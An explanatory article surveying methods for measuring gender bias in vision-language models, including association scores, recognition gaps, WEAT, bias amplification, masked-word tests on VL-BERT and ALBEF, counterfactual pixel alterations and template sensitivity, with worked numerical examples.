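# Measuring gender bias in vision-language models with stereotyped professions, activities and objects

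## What it means for a model to link a concept with a gender

A vision-language model is trained on images paired with text so that it can relate the two. People use such models to search photo collections, caption pictures, answer questions about them and generate new ones. Much of the training data comes from the web, where some jobs, pastimes and belongings appear mostly with women and others mostly with men, and the models learn these patterns. Researchers who study gender bias in these models try to measure how strongly they have learned them.

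In *Worst of Both Worlds*, Srinivasan and Bisk (2021) gave VL-BERT, a vision-language model, photographs of people with everyday objects, each with a caption that was missing one word. They then measured the probability that the model assigned to each candidate for the missing word. When the photograph showed a man holding a purse, VL-BERT assigned "purse" a low probability.

Here "purse" is the concept, the profession, activity or object whose link with gender the test measures. The man in the photograph is the gender cue, the part of the input that signals gender. The cue could also be in the text, such as the word "man" in the caption. Most tests change the cue, try to keep everything else the same, and measure how the model's treatment of the concept changes.

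Someone has to decide the gender of each person in the test photographs. Srinivasan and Bisk used pictures of people who had identified themselves as male- or female-presenting, which few large image collections allow. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) used the more common method of sorting photographs by the labels that annotators had given the people in them, such as "mother" and "wife" or "son" and "groom". They kept only pictures with a single gender label. They call this perceived gender because it records what an onlooker saw, and they concede that onlookers can be wrong and that a two-way split leaves out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman.

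### Three kinds of model and what each gives out

What a researcher can learn about such a link depends on the model's output. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known contrastive model. It has one component for images and another for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers. Both lists have the same number of entries, so a photograph can be compared directly with a phrase. Researchers usually compare them by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' magnitudes. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) describes training as raising the similarity between an image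 and its own caption and lowering the similarity between that image and the other captions in the same batch. The original CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs, according to *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025).

CLIP outputs only similarity scores between images and text. Because its raw scores are not probabilities, Hall and colleagues left it out of an experiment on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers can still use the scores to test whether CLIP links a concept with a gender. They can compare the phrase "a nurse" with photographs of women and of men, or use the phrase as a classifier by counting every sufficiently similar picture as a nurse. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) reviews another method, which starts from a query that doesn't specify gender, such as "a person is cooking".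 The model ranks a collection of photographs by their similarity to the query, and the researcher counts the women and men near the top.

CLIP gives the word "briefcase" the same embedding whoever is in the picture. Fusion models such as VL-BERT, VisualBERT and LXMERT process words and image regions together, so a word's embedding changes with the picture beside it. *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (Ross, Katz and Barbu, 2020) illustrates this with four words: man, woman, lawyer and teacher. A text-only model has four embeddings for them. With pictures of male and female lawyers and teachers added, a fusion model has twelve, including one for "lawyer" beside a woman lawyer and another for "lawyer" beside a man who teaches. Fusion models learn largely by masked-word prediction, which means predicting a hidden word in a caption from the remaining words and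 the image. After training, a researcher can hide "purse" in a caption and read off the probability the model assigns to every candidate word.

Generative models, the third kind, answer in words or draw pictures. Those that answer in words usually consist of a pretrained language model, a pretrained image encoder, and a small adaptor that translates image representations into a form the language model can use (*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, 2024). Outsiders often see only the replies of a commercial system of this kind. *VisBias* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and three other models using only their replies. The models answered multiple-choice questions about a pictured person's education, answered yes-or-no questions comparing two people, wrote descriptions, and filled in a form with 20 personal attributes.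 The last two tasks never mention bias, and the researcher has to find it in the pattern of many replies.

Replies pose a problem that similarities do not, because a model asked which of two pictured people is the nurse may reply that it cannot tell. *Melange* (2026), a benchmark that scores models by the share of such neutral answers, gives three possible explanations for a high share: the model has no bias, it tends to abstain, or it recognises images poorly and answers "unknown" by default. The benchmark therefore separately checks whether each model can recognise the attributes in the picture at all.

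To test an image generator, the researcher repeatedly requests a picture of a profession without naming a gender, then counts how many pictures show women and how many show men. Lee and colleagues reproduce an example from Cho and colleagues in which every picture Stable Diffusion generated for "nurse" showed a woman and every picture for "salesperson" showed a man. Here too, the gender being counted is perceived gender, but the people in these pictures do not exist, so they have no gender identity that an annotator could mislabel.

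The three kinds overlap. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) stresses that many systems combine several training methods, and Ghate and colleagues note that popular image generators contain CLIP. A link between a concept and a gender in CLIP may therefore carry over to systems that are very different from it.

### Association scores and recognition gaps

One of the two measurements that researchers call "bias" is the association score, which measures how much more strongly a model links a concept with one gender than with the other. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) computes it for contrastive models by taking a phrase's average cosine similarity to a set of men's faces and subtracting its average similarity to a set of women's faces. Each phrase names an occupation or activity, and a positive score means a stronger link with men. The test has no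 right or wrong answers because none of the pictures show anyone at work.

A model has a recognition gap when it recognises a concept that is actually in the picture more accurately for one gender than for the other. Hall and colleagues measured this for CLIP and for two systems built on it, Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel. Their main test set held 25,215 photographs and 408 concepts, each appearing in at least 50 pictures of women and 50 of men. For each concept, they calculated the difference in average precision, a standard measure of recognition accuracy, between the men's pictures and the women's. All three systems recognised neckties more accurately when the wearer was a man. For 20 objects with CLIP and 15 with Detic, the gap exceeded five points in the same direction on both the main test set and a second image collection. Averaged over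 all concepts, the differences nearly vanished because gaps favouring men offset gaps favouring women.

An invented example shows how the two measurements can differ. Suppose two contrastive models classify a photograph as showing a briefcase when its similarity to "briefcase" exceeds 0.25. Both are tested on eight photographs, four of men and four of women, half of them with a briefcase.

| | Men, briefcase | Men, no briefcase | Women, briefcase | Women, no briefcase | Association score (men minus women) | Accuracy, men / women |
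|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.16, 0.16 | +0.04 | 100% / 100% |
| Model B | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.16, 0.16 | 0.31, 0.23 | 0.27, 0.19 | 0 | 100% / 50% |

Model A places every picture of a man 0.04 closer to "briefcase" than the matching picture of a woman, but it makes no mistakes because the object affects the similarity far more than the person's gender does. Model B has no association on average, but its similarities are noisier for women, and it gets half of the women's pictures wrong.

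Both faults can do harm, but in different situations. A photo search that uses Model A and displays two results for "briefcase" will show two men, although the model recognises the women's briefcases correctly. Model A's tilt would also cause errors when the evidence from the object is weak, as with a briefcase half hidden behind a desk. Model B would fail women in any task that depends on finding the object, and an association test would not detect the problem. The purse case lies between the two. The object is in the picture, so there is a right answer, but the measurement is a probability, and a lower probability becomes an error only when another word becomes more probable.

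A recognition gap can arise without a stereotype. Hall and colleagues examined the gap they had measured and found that annotators labelled different things as neckties in pictures of men and pictures of women. The prominence of hair also differed. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in the photographs.

Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between intrinsic measures, which are based on a model's embeddings, and extrinsic measures, which are based on its performance on a task. They report an ongoing disagreement about intrinsic measures. Some researchers hold that bias in the embeddings often doesn't reach the user, while others answer that nobody can guarantee it will remain confined to the embeddings.

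### From word vectors to labelled pictures

Association scores predate vision-language models and come from work on word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the words that surround it in a large body of text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied professions in an embedding trained on Google News articles. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" to get a direction, and measured how far each occupation lies along it. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. They argued that a difference between the distances from "nurse" to "woman" and from "nurse" to "man" suggests bias. Closeness to "woman" alone proves little, in their view, because "nurse" is also fairly close to "man", since all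 these words refer to people.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also condensed the matter into one number. From ten word pairs, such as she and he or mother and father, they extracted a common gender direction *g*, and then averaged the size of the cosine between *g* and every word that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = mean of |cos(*w*, *g*)| over all neutral words *w*

For 327 occupations, the value was 0.08. As a test of whether the geometry matched what people believe, ten American crowd workers judged each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. Their judgments had a moderate rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions along the she-he direction.

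Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, supplied the test that most later work adapts. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, a psychological procedure that times how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Their Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, needs four sets of words. Let *X* be {programmer, engineer}, *Y* {nurse, teacher}, *A* {man, male} and *B* {woman, female}. Each word *w* in *X* or *Y* first gets a score of its own:

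s(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *a* in *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *b* in *B*

The effect size then compares the two groups of words:

d = (mean of s over *X* − mean of s over *Y*) / standard deviation of s over *X* and *Y* together

Suppose the individual scores are 0.10 for programmer, 0.06 for engineer, -0.08 for nurse and -0.04 for teacher. The group means are 0.08 and -0.06, the standard deviation is about 0.073, and the effect size d is about 1.9. A permutation test reshuffles the words between *X* and *Y* to estimate how often chance would produce a difference at least this large. Four words can be split into two equal groups in six ways, and only the original split gives a difference this large, so the p-value is one in six. Four words are therefore too few to rule out chance, even with a large effect size.

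Because of the division by the standard deviation, d would still be 1.9 if all four scores were ten times smaller. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two groups separate, but is a poor measure of how far apart they are. WEAT also systematically overestimates bias, as Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 (cited in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, 2024). Lee and colleagues report Berg and colleagues' finding that, on vision-language models, the effect size is sensitive to the model's architecture, the dataset and even small changes of wording.

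The other ancestor works with labelled pictures. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, took imSitu, a collection whose labels state what activity a picture shows and who is doing it, and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. After dropping concepts that seldom involve people, they had 212 activities and 66 objects. For each they counted:

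share of men = pictures with a man / (pictures with a man + pictures with a woman)

Then they trained a model on the labelled pictures, ran it on new ones, and counted again in its predictions. Women were about 67% of the people cooking in the training pictures and 84% in the predictions. The paper's abstract gives 33% and 68% for cooking, which are the differences between the women's and men's shares before and after training. Some other activities shifted further, such as serving, where men were 40% of the people in the training pictures and 12% in the predictions. On average, the imbalance grew by 5.0 percentage points for activities and 3.6 for objects.

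Zhao and colleagues call this bias amplification. Like an association score, it counts how often a concept and a gender go together, but its baseline is the training data, whereas the simpler scores use equality. Researchers still dispute which baseline is right. Recognition errors also affect the measure. If the new pictures resemble the training pictures, as Zhao and colleagues assume, the model either labelled some cooking men as women or missed the cooking in pictures of men. Their models were also narrower than CLIP and its successors because they could choose only from a fixed set of labels.

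### Where the concept lists come from

Every one of these scores needs a list of concepts, and a test can only find associations with concepts on its list. Some researchers take their concepts from labour statistics. National statistics offices publish the share of women in each occupation, so "nurse" is labelled as tied to women because most nurses are women. Anyone can check the label, which is based on a measured share rather than someone's judgement. However, labour statistics describe who does a job, which can differ from what people imagine, and they don't cover objects such as purses. It is also unclear how to interpret a model whose associations match the statistics. Caliskan and colleagues described some of the associations they found as "veridical", meaning that they reflect how gender is actually distributed over careers.

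Asking people what they regard as stereotypical avoids that problem and works for any concept. Srinivasan and Bisk asked ten people about 50 objects and kept the 40 on which a majority agreed with the proposed label. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, proposed no labels and asked 80 people in the United States whether COCO's 80 objects were stereotypically associated with women, with men or with neither. Only 13 objects were marked as stereotyped by more than half of the people asked about them. For example, 21 of 23 people tied handbags to women, and 14 of 18 tied trucks to men. Nobody saw a stereotype in 18 of the objects. Each person judged only part of the list, so the figure for each object rests on 11 to 30 answers, all from one country.

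Many tests inherit their lists from psychology and from earlier research on text. WEAT took its men's and women's names, career and family words, and science and arts words from the psychological tests it imitates, and Ross and colleagues reused them for fusion models along with a list of occupations. Inherited lists make results comparable across decades and kinds of model. On the occupation list, the effect size for men against women was 0.91 in VisualBERT and 1.80 in ViLBERT, a similar model. But the lists contain words, and a vision-language test needs pictures of the same things. Ross and colleagues could not find enough women and men in the required roles in two standard image collections, so they gathered most of their 10,228 images through Google. When Ghate and colleagues replaced the inherited pleasant and unpleasant words and images with ones that people had rated for pleasantness,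 the variance of the results in text-only tests fell by a third.

The remaining source is a broad list that nobody chose for its stereotypes, such as the activities in imSitu or the objects in COCO. Using such a list can reveal a link that no researcher would have thought to test, but a researcher may also read a stereotype into any difference that turns up. Zhao and colleagues gave as problematic examples knives, forks and spoons, which leaned towards women, and keyboards and computer mice, which leaned towards men. Wang and colleagues asked people about the same objects. Of the 22 respondents, one tied knives to women and two tied them to men, and nobody tied spoons or keyboards to either gender. The imbalances that Zhao and colleagues counted are real, but on this evidence hardly any Americans would recognise them as stereotypes.

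In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues showed participants search results with deliberate mistakes, such as a photograph of a woman wrongly returned for "oven" or, as a control, for "bowl". Participants, especially women, found mistakes that reinforced a stereotype more hurtful, but the researchers detected little immediate change in participants' beliefs or behaviour.

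## Masked-word tests on objects, activities and occupations

The masked-word test for gender began with text-only models. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, devised it for BERT, a language model that learns by predicting hidden words. To test whether BERT links "programmer" with men, they hid the first word of "he is a programmer" and read off the probability that BERT assigned to "he". BERT may favour "he" in almost any sentence of that form, so they then hid "programmer" as well, read off the probability of "he" again, and took the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. The score for "programmer" is this logarithm for "he" minus the same logarithm for "she".

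Suppose the probability of "he" is 0.60 with "programmer" visible and 0.40 without it, and the probability of "she" is 0.10 with it and 0.20 without it. The logarithms of these ratios are ln 1.5, about 0.41, and ln 0.5, about -0.69. The score is the difference between them, 1.10 toward men. Kurita and colleagues found that this score detected bias in BERT better than measures based on cosine similarity.

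Two later studies added pictures to masked-word tests. Srinivasan and Bisk tested objects in VL-BERT, and Zhang, Wang and Sang tested activities and occupations in three other fusion models. The models date from 2019 to 2022, so the results describe an earlier generation of models than the one now in use.

### Purses, suits and beer

Srinivasan and Bisk began with three pairs of objects, each with one stereotypically tied to women and then one tied to men: apron and suit, purse and briefcase, wine and beer. They chose aprons, suits and briefcases because of old ideas about who cooks and who goes out to work, and the drinks because earlier research had described wine as feminine and beer as masculine. The two objects in a pair share a template, such as "The man is carrying a (blank)", in which "woman" or "person" can replace "man". For each object they gathered six photographs of men with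 it and six of women, for a total of 72.

Unlike Kurita and colleagues, they hid the object and left the gendered word visible. Their score has two steps:

S(*E*, *g*) = ln [ P(*E* | *g*) / P(*E* | neutral) ]

B(*E*) = S(*E*, *f*) − S(*E*, *m*)

*E* is the object and *g* is the gender, female (*f*) or male (*m*). P(*E* | *g*) is the probability of the object's name when the input contains a cue for that gender. A positive B means the object is associated with women, and a negative B means it is associated with men. Srinivasan and Bisk computed three versions, which differ in the gender cue and the neutral case.

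| Version | Gender cue | Neutral case |
|---|---|---|
| Language | "man" or "woman" in the caption, beside a photograph of the object | "person" in the caption, beside the same photograph |
| Image | a man or a woman in the photograph, with "person" in the caption | the same caption without a photograph |
| Pretraining | "man" or "woman" in the caption, without a photograph | the same caption given to text-only BERT |

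In an invented example of the language version, VL-BERT assigns "purse" a probability of 0.08 when the caption has "woman", 0.02 when it has "man" and 0.04 when it has "person". S is then ln 2, about 0.69, for women and ln 0.5, about -0.69, for men, and B, the difference between them, is ln 4, about 1.39. The neutral probability cancels out of B because it appears in both terms. It only shows how the difference arises, and here "woman" doubles the probability while "man" halves it. The neutral case also cancels out of the image version.

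In the pretraining version, BERT's probabilities do not cancel, because they differ between the two captions. Suppose VL-BERT assigns "purse" the same 0.08 and 0.02 without a photograph, and BERT assigns it 0.06 after "woman" and 0.01 after "man". BERT's own score is ln 6, about 1.79, so B is 1.39 minus 1.79, or about -0.4. An object can therefore have a negative score in this version even if VL-BERT associates it with women, as long as BERT does so more strongly.

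In the language version, "purse" was much more probable after "woman" than after "man". The probabilities of "briefcase", "apron" and "beer" also depended heavily on the gendered word, while those of "suit" and "wine" hardly did. In the image version, photographs of women raised the probabilities of "purse" and "apron" more than photographs of men did, while photographs of men had the larger effect on "briefcase" and "beer". The differences for "suit" and "wine" were again small.

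Srinivasan and Bisk also give the probabilities for two photographs in which the stereotype outweighed the object. For the man with the purse, "purse" had a probability of 0.0018 and "briefcase" 0.4944, a clear recognition error in which the wrong word was about 275 times as probable as the right one. For the other photograph, which shows a briefcase, "purse" had a probability of 0.084 and "briefcase" 0.067, close enough that a slightly different photograph might have reversed the order. Srinivasan and Bisk chose both as illustrations and do not report how often such errors occurred across the 72 photographs.

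B alone could not have revealed these errors, because it compares the same word across genders and does not compare different words. It also does not reflect how probable the word is. Probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002 give the same B of 1.39 as 0.08 and 0.02, although a model with the smaller pair would almost never predict "purse" for anyone.

Srinivasan and Bisk then tested the longer list of 40 objects, this time without photographs. For most of them, VL-BERT's score matched the direction of the stereotype. When they subtracted BERT's score from VL-BERT's, most of the objects had shifted towards men, as the objects in the three pairs had. For example, VL-BERT still tied "cat" to women, but less strongly than BERT did. "Cigar" was an exception and shifted away from men, although VL-BERT still tied it to them.

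These results rest on weak evidence, because an object needed only six votes from the ten people surveyed to stay on the list. If each person had voted by tossing a coin, an object would have received at least six votes about 38% of the time. Some objects on the list might therefore fail a larger survey, and a mismatch between VL-BERT and a label may be due to an error in the label.

Six photographs per gender is also a small sample, and one photograph can strongly affect the score because the image version averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose "purse" has a probability of 0.01 in all six photographs of men and in five of the six photographs of women, but 0.31 in the last one, where the purse fills the frame. The average is 0.06 for women and 0.01 for men, so B is ln 6, or about 1.79, which is larger than in the worked case above. Averaging the logarithms instead,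 as the language version does, would give a B of only 0.57.

Srinivasan and Bisk acknowledge further limits. Their captions are all in English, and everyone in the photographs identified as white or black.

### Whether pictures caused the shift towards men

Differences between BERT and VL-BERT may not be an effect of the pictures, because VL-BERT's training added new pictures and new sentences at the same time. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *VL-BERT*, started from BERT's parameters and continued training on Conceptual Captions, a large collection of web images with captions, together with books and English Wikipedia. Captions differ from ordinary prose because most of them are short descriptions of what is visible. If they mention men with briefcases and beer more often than ordinary prose does, a model could shift towards men from the words alone.

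*Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (2021), which studies word meaning rather than gender, compares VisualBERT with a suitable control, a text-only model with the same architecture and number of parameters, trained on the same captions without the images. Any difference between the two models is therefore due to the images. Srinivasan and Bisk had no such control for VL-BERT, so their result supports the narrower claim that training on images and captions together shifted the model's associations for most of the tested objects towards men.

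### The same photograph, read as the other gender

The image version of B compares photographs of men with separate photographs of women. Zhang, Wang and Sang (2022), in *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, distrust such comparisons. A man and a woman cooking in two photographs may be in different kitchens and different light, and the pan may be half out of the frame in only one picture. Any of these differences can change the probability of "cooking", and a score that compares the two pictures would count that change as gender bias.

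CounterBias compares each photograph with an altered copy of itself. It changes the pixels very slightly, until the model classifies the person as the other gender, but the picture looks the same to people. In a photograph of someone cooking, for example, the kitchen, the pan and the pose stay as they were. The code released for the model ALBEF, *CounterBias_Activity.py*, contains a standard routine for such changes. The routine calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would push the model's output in the desired direction, then moves every pixel that way by the same tiny amount.

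The score is a ratio:

score = change in the probability of the concept / change in the probability of the gender

For a photograph of a man cooking, a model might give "cooking" a probability of 0.30 and "man" a probability of 0.95. If the alteration lowers these to 0.18 and 0.15, the score is the drop for "cooking" (0.12) divided by the drop for "man" (0.80), or 0.15. Dividing by the drop for the gender word makes scores comparable across pictures, because some alterations change that word's probability more than others.

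The division also makes the score unstable when the alteration barely changes the reading of gender. If "man" falls only from 0.55 to 0.45, the same drop of 0.12 in "cooking" gives a score of 1.2. If "man" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the score is 6. A few such pictures can dominate an average. For example, nine scores of 0.15 and one of 6 have a mean of about 0.74 but a median of 0.15. The average is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher excludes pictures in which the gender reading hardly changed.

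For the test, Zhang and colleagues built VL-Bias, a collection of about 24,000 image-text pairs. About 13,000 show 52 activities, and about 11,000 show 13 occupations. The activities range from baking, sewing and fishing to coughing, standing and staring. The occupations are athlete, chef, doctor, engineer, farmer, footballer, judge, mechanic, nurse, pilot, police, runner and soldier. Only nurse is widely thought of as women's work, so an average over the 13 could lean towards men because of which occupations are on the list. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (Qiu, Dou and colleagues, 2023) later merged the collection's images into a larger set.

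Zhang and colleagues applied the test to ALBEF, TCL and ViLT, fusion models released in 2021 and 2022, and concluded that gender bias was prevalent in models of this kind. They also compared the models with text-only BERT. Like the comparison between BERT and VL-BERT, this one lacks a text-only model trained on the same captions.

The released script for activities computes a somewhat different number from the ratio above. It first gives ALBEF the original photograph with the caption "A (blank) is in the picture" and checks whether "man" or "woman" is more probable. If "man" is more probable, it then uses the caption "The man is (blank)" and records the probability of the activity. Next it loads the altered photograph and does the same with the caption "The woman is (blank)". Because the picture and the caption change together, the score cannot separate their effects, whereas Srinivasan and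 Bisk had kept the two cues separate.

The script also sets the change in gender to 1 for a man and -1 for a woman, without checking which gender the model predicts for the altered picture. This avoids a small denominator, but a failed alteration would count as a complete success. The script divides the change in the activity's probability by the original probability to get the numerator. The man who is cooking would score 0.12 divided by 0.30, or 0.40, instead of the 0.15 given by the ratio.

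The size of a relative change depends on the starting value. Suppose the original photograph shows a woman cooking, with a probability of 0.18 for "cooking", and the altered copy that the model reads as a man has 0.30. The probabilities and the direction of the bias are the same as before, but the script's score is now 0.12 divided by 0.18, or 0.67. A relative decrease can't exceed 100%, but a relative increase has no upper limit, so the script's averages depend on how many of the photographs show women.

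Finally, the script keeps only the probabilities of the listed activities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose "cooking" has a raw probability of 0.006, "baking" 0.004 and all the other listed activities together 0.010. The rescaled value for "cooking" is then 0.30. If "baking" were not on the list, it would be 0.375, even with the same model and picture.

### An alteration that people cannot see

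CounterBias removes the problem of mismatched photographs, but its altered pictures introduce another. To a person, the original and the copy appear to show the same man. The routine changes the model's prediction of his gender by finding pixel changes to which that particular model is sensitive, and these need not resemble anything that distinguishes women from men in real photographs. They may also affect how the model processes the pan or the stove. The probability of "cooking" could then fall for a reason unrelated to gender, and the score would still count the fall as bias.

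As a control for this, a researcher could make equally small pixel changes that don't alter the model's prediction of gender, and measure how much the probability of "cooking" shifts. Only a shift larger than this baseline would suggest an effect of gender.

Unlike tests with ordinary photographs, the method isolates the model's internal reading of gender and tests whether its reading of the activity depends on it. This gives evidence of a link inside the model, but an invisible change is weak evidence that the model treats actual pictures of women and men differently. Researchers have since made visible changes. For example, *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, edits only the face in real photographs.

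The routine also needs access to the model's internals. It alters pictures according to each model's sensitivities, so the altered pictures for ALBEF differ from those for ViLT, and the two models' scores come from slightly different tests.

### How many of the activities are stereotyped

Zhang and colleagues checked their list of 52 activities with a much stricter survey than Srinivasan and Bisk's. They asked 100 workers and counted an activity as stereotyped only if 90% of the workers agreed. Nineteen activities met this threshold.

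With ten people, a 90% rule requires nine votes, while a bare majority requires six. Applied to the survey of everyday objects by Wang and colleagues, the 90% rule would keep handbags but drop trucks. It keeps only the most obvious stereotypes, while a bare majority of ten lets in doubtful ones. The shares of "stereotyped" concepts in the two studies, 40 of 50 objects and 19 of 52 activities, therefore cannot be compared. The studies also chose their concepts differently, since Srinivasan and Bisk proposed labels for objects they already suspected of being stereotyped.

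The other 33 activities have no agreed stereotype, so an average over all 52 doesn't measure stereotyping alone. A link between one of these 33 and men could still skew a photo search, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned a stereotype. Researchers measuring stereotypes should report the 19 stereotyped activities separately.

The 33 also serve as a comparison group. If a model's scores were just as large for them as for the 19, the scores would probably reflect something other than stereotypes, such as noise from the altered pixels or chance patterns in the training data. If the scores were clearly larger for the 19, and in the direction the workers named, the case that CounterBias detects stereotypes would be much stronger.

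### Sensitivity to the template

The result of every masked-word test also depends on the sentence around the blank. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the templates of earlier tests while keeping their meaning, and had a small group of language researchers review the new versions. They then ran the old and new templates on RoBERTa, a text-only model similar to BERT. One of the tests applied the score of Kurita and colleagues to positive and negative personality traits.

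| Template | Positive traits that lean towards men | Negative traits that lean towards men |
|---|---|---|
| "(person) is (trait)", the original | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "(person) was (trait)" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "(person) can be described as (trait)" | 6.1% | 2.7% |

Changing the original template to the past tense would reverse a researcher's conclusion that RoBERTa ties most negative traits to women. The two columns rise and fall together, which suggests that the wording changed the general balance between male and female words and had little to do with the individual traits. Kurita and colleagues' score divides by a second probability to remove that general balance, but the correction evidently failed in this experiment.

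A test on occupations was also unstable. The model is given a sentence about a person with some occupation and a second sentence that replaces the occupation with "man" or "woman", and must classify whether the second follows from the first. The right answer is always that it is impossible to tell. With the original template, the share of right answers differed by 11.4 percentage points between the "woman" and "man" versions. When Seshadri and colleagues changed the sentences from active to passive voice, the gap reversed and grew to 17.5 points.

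Srinivasan and Bisk adapted their test from Kurita and colleagues and used one template for each pair of objects. If a template raises or lowers the probability of "purse" equally after "man" and "woman", that effect cancels out of B. Any effect that differs between the two remains, and its size can't be determined from a single template. For example, "The woman is holding a (blank)" might give a quite different score from "The woman is carrying a (blank)".

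Zhang and colleagues used four templates and reported how much the scores varied between them, which is a clear improvement. But an average over only four sentences still depends heavily on which ones the researcher wrote. Seshadri and colleagues also used four rewordings of the template in the table above, and their results for negative traits had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

The wording of a question also affects newer models that answer in words. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, tested five such models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4-multimodal. They showed each model 5,010 pictures of faces and asked whether the person had each of 100 personality traits, such as bravery. They worded every question in five ways, including "Is the person in the image brave?" and "Does the person look brave?". The probability of "Yes" differed significantly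 between the wordings.

That result is about the overall level of the answers. A model could answer yes more often to "look" than to "is" for women and men alike, without any change in the difference between the genders. The finding therefore shows that wording affects these models' answers, but not how much it affects the measured gender bias. The experiments of Seshadri and colleagues give more direct evidence because the bias score itself changed, though they used an older text-only model.

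Using more wordings also means choosing how to combine their results. Malik and colleagues count a trait as biased if any of the five wordings shows a statistically significant difference between groups. At the usual 5% level, five independent tests of an unbiased model would produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. Answers to similar questions are not independent, so the real rate is probably lower, but it still rises with each added wording. Averaging over the wordings avoids this increase but hides a bias that appears in only one of them.

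### From the hidden word to the finished system

The choice of hidden word and the interpretation of the result matter as much as the template. *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2023) returns to the original idea of hiding the gendered word. It removes both "woman" and "her" from a caption such as "A woman walking her dog", and LXMERT and ALBEF then predict the missing words from the image and the remaining text. The concepts tested are the 100 nouns that most often accompany gendered words in the training captions, rather than nouns chosen for their stereotypes.

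The first scoring method added up the probabilities of all male, all female and all neutral words. The three totals were almost equal, so the comparison was inconclusive. The second method recorded only the gender of the single most probable word, and this gave usable results. Both methods used the same model outputs, so a masked-word test may find a clear pattern or none depending on how the outputs are scored.

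Their main question was whether bias in the masked-word test carries over to the tasks for which people later adapt a model. To find out, they trained the models further on captions in which neutral words replaced gendered ones, such as "person" for "woman". Afterwards, LXMERT's bias in the masked-word test was closer to zero. However, after further training to answer questions about pictures, the treated models showed no consistent improvement over the untreated ones on the same kind of bias measure. The outcome varied with the model, the task and the gender group. In image search, whatever their scores had been, the models mostly returned pictures labelled neutral when given a caption with no gendered word, but they returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women.

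Cabello and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of bias are independent. The evidence is moderate. Most of the results come from a single training run per model, and such measures often vary between runs. The gender labels came from the captions, and on COCO they matched human annotators' labels for only 66.3% of the images. Even so, the experiment is a direct reason not to use ALBEF's VL-Bias score to predict how a search engine or question-answering system built on ALBEF would behave.

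The distinction Srinivasan and Bisk drew between language and image is also less clear in newer models. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models that answer in words, using questions such as "Is there a female doctor in the photo?". It replaces a model's activations one layer at a time to measure how much of gender's effect on the answer passes through the layers that process the image and how much through those that process language.

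The relative contribution of the vision and language layers varies from model to model. In LLaVA-1.5, the contribution of the language layers grows with depth, while that of the vision layers stays flat at around 30%. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, the vision layers contribute 44% to 48%, nearly as much as the language layers on one of the two image collections. In InstructBLIP, the vision layers contribute almost nothing when the question names an occupation, but they dominate when it does not. Some language layers exceed 100%, so these percentages are not shares of a whole. A researcher who finds the stronger gender cue in the caption for one model therefore cannot assume the same for another.

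## Word lists tested on CLIP

Researchers test a word list on CLIP by comparing captions with pictures, because CLIP does not fill in blanks. They put each word into a template such as "a photo of a (word)", embed the caption and portraits of women and men, and compare the caption's average cosine similarity to the women's portraits with its average similarity to the men's. Nobody in the portraits is at work, so tools and workplaces cannot explain a difference between the two averages.

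Whether a difference of 0.02 is large depends on how much the similarities vary from one portrait to the next. Researchers therefore divide it by the standard deviation:

d(*c*) = [mean of cos(*c*, *x*) over pictures *x* of women − mean of cos(*c*, *x*) over pictures *x* of men] / standard deviation of cos(*c*, *x*) over all pictures

Suppose the caption "a photo of a nurse" has an average similarity of 0.24 to the women's portraits and 0.22 to the men's, and the standard deviation is 0.02. Then d is (0.24 − 0.22) / 0.02 = 1. A negative d would mean the caption was more similar to the men's portraits.

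Unlike the effect size in the original word test, d(*c*) describes a single word, and the standard deviation in its denominator depends on how varied the pictures are. In a collection with more varied lighting and poses, the standard deviation might be 0.04, and the same gap of 0.02 would give a d of only 0.5, so values of d from different picture collections are not comparable.

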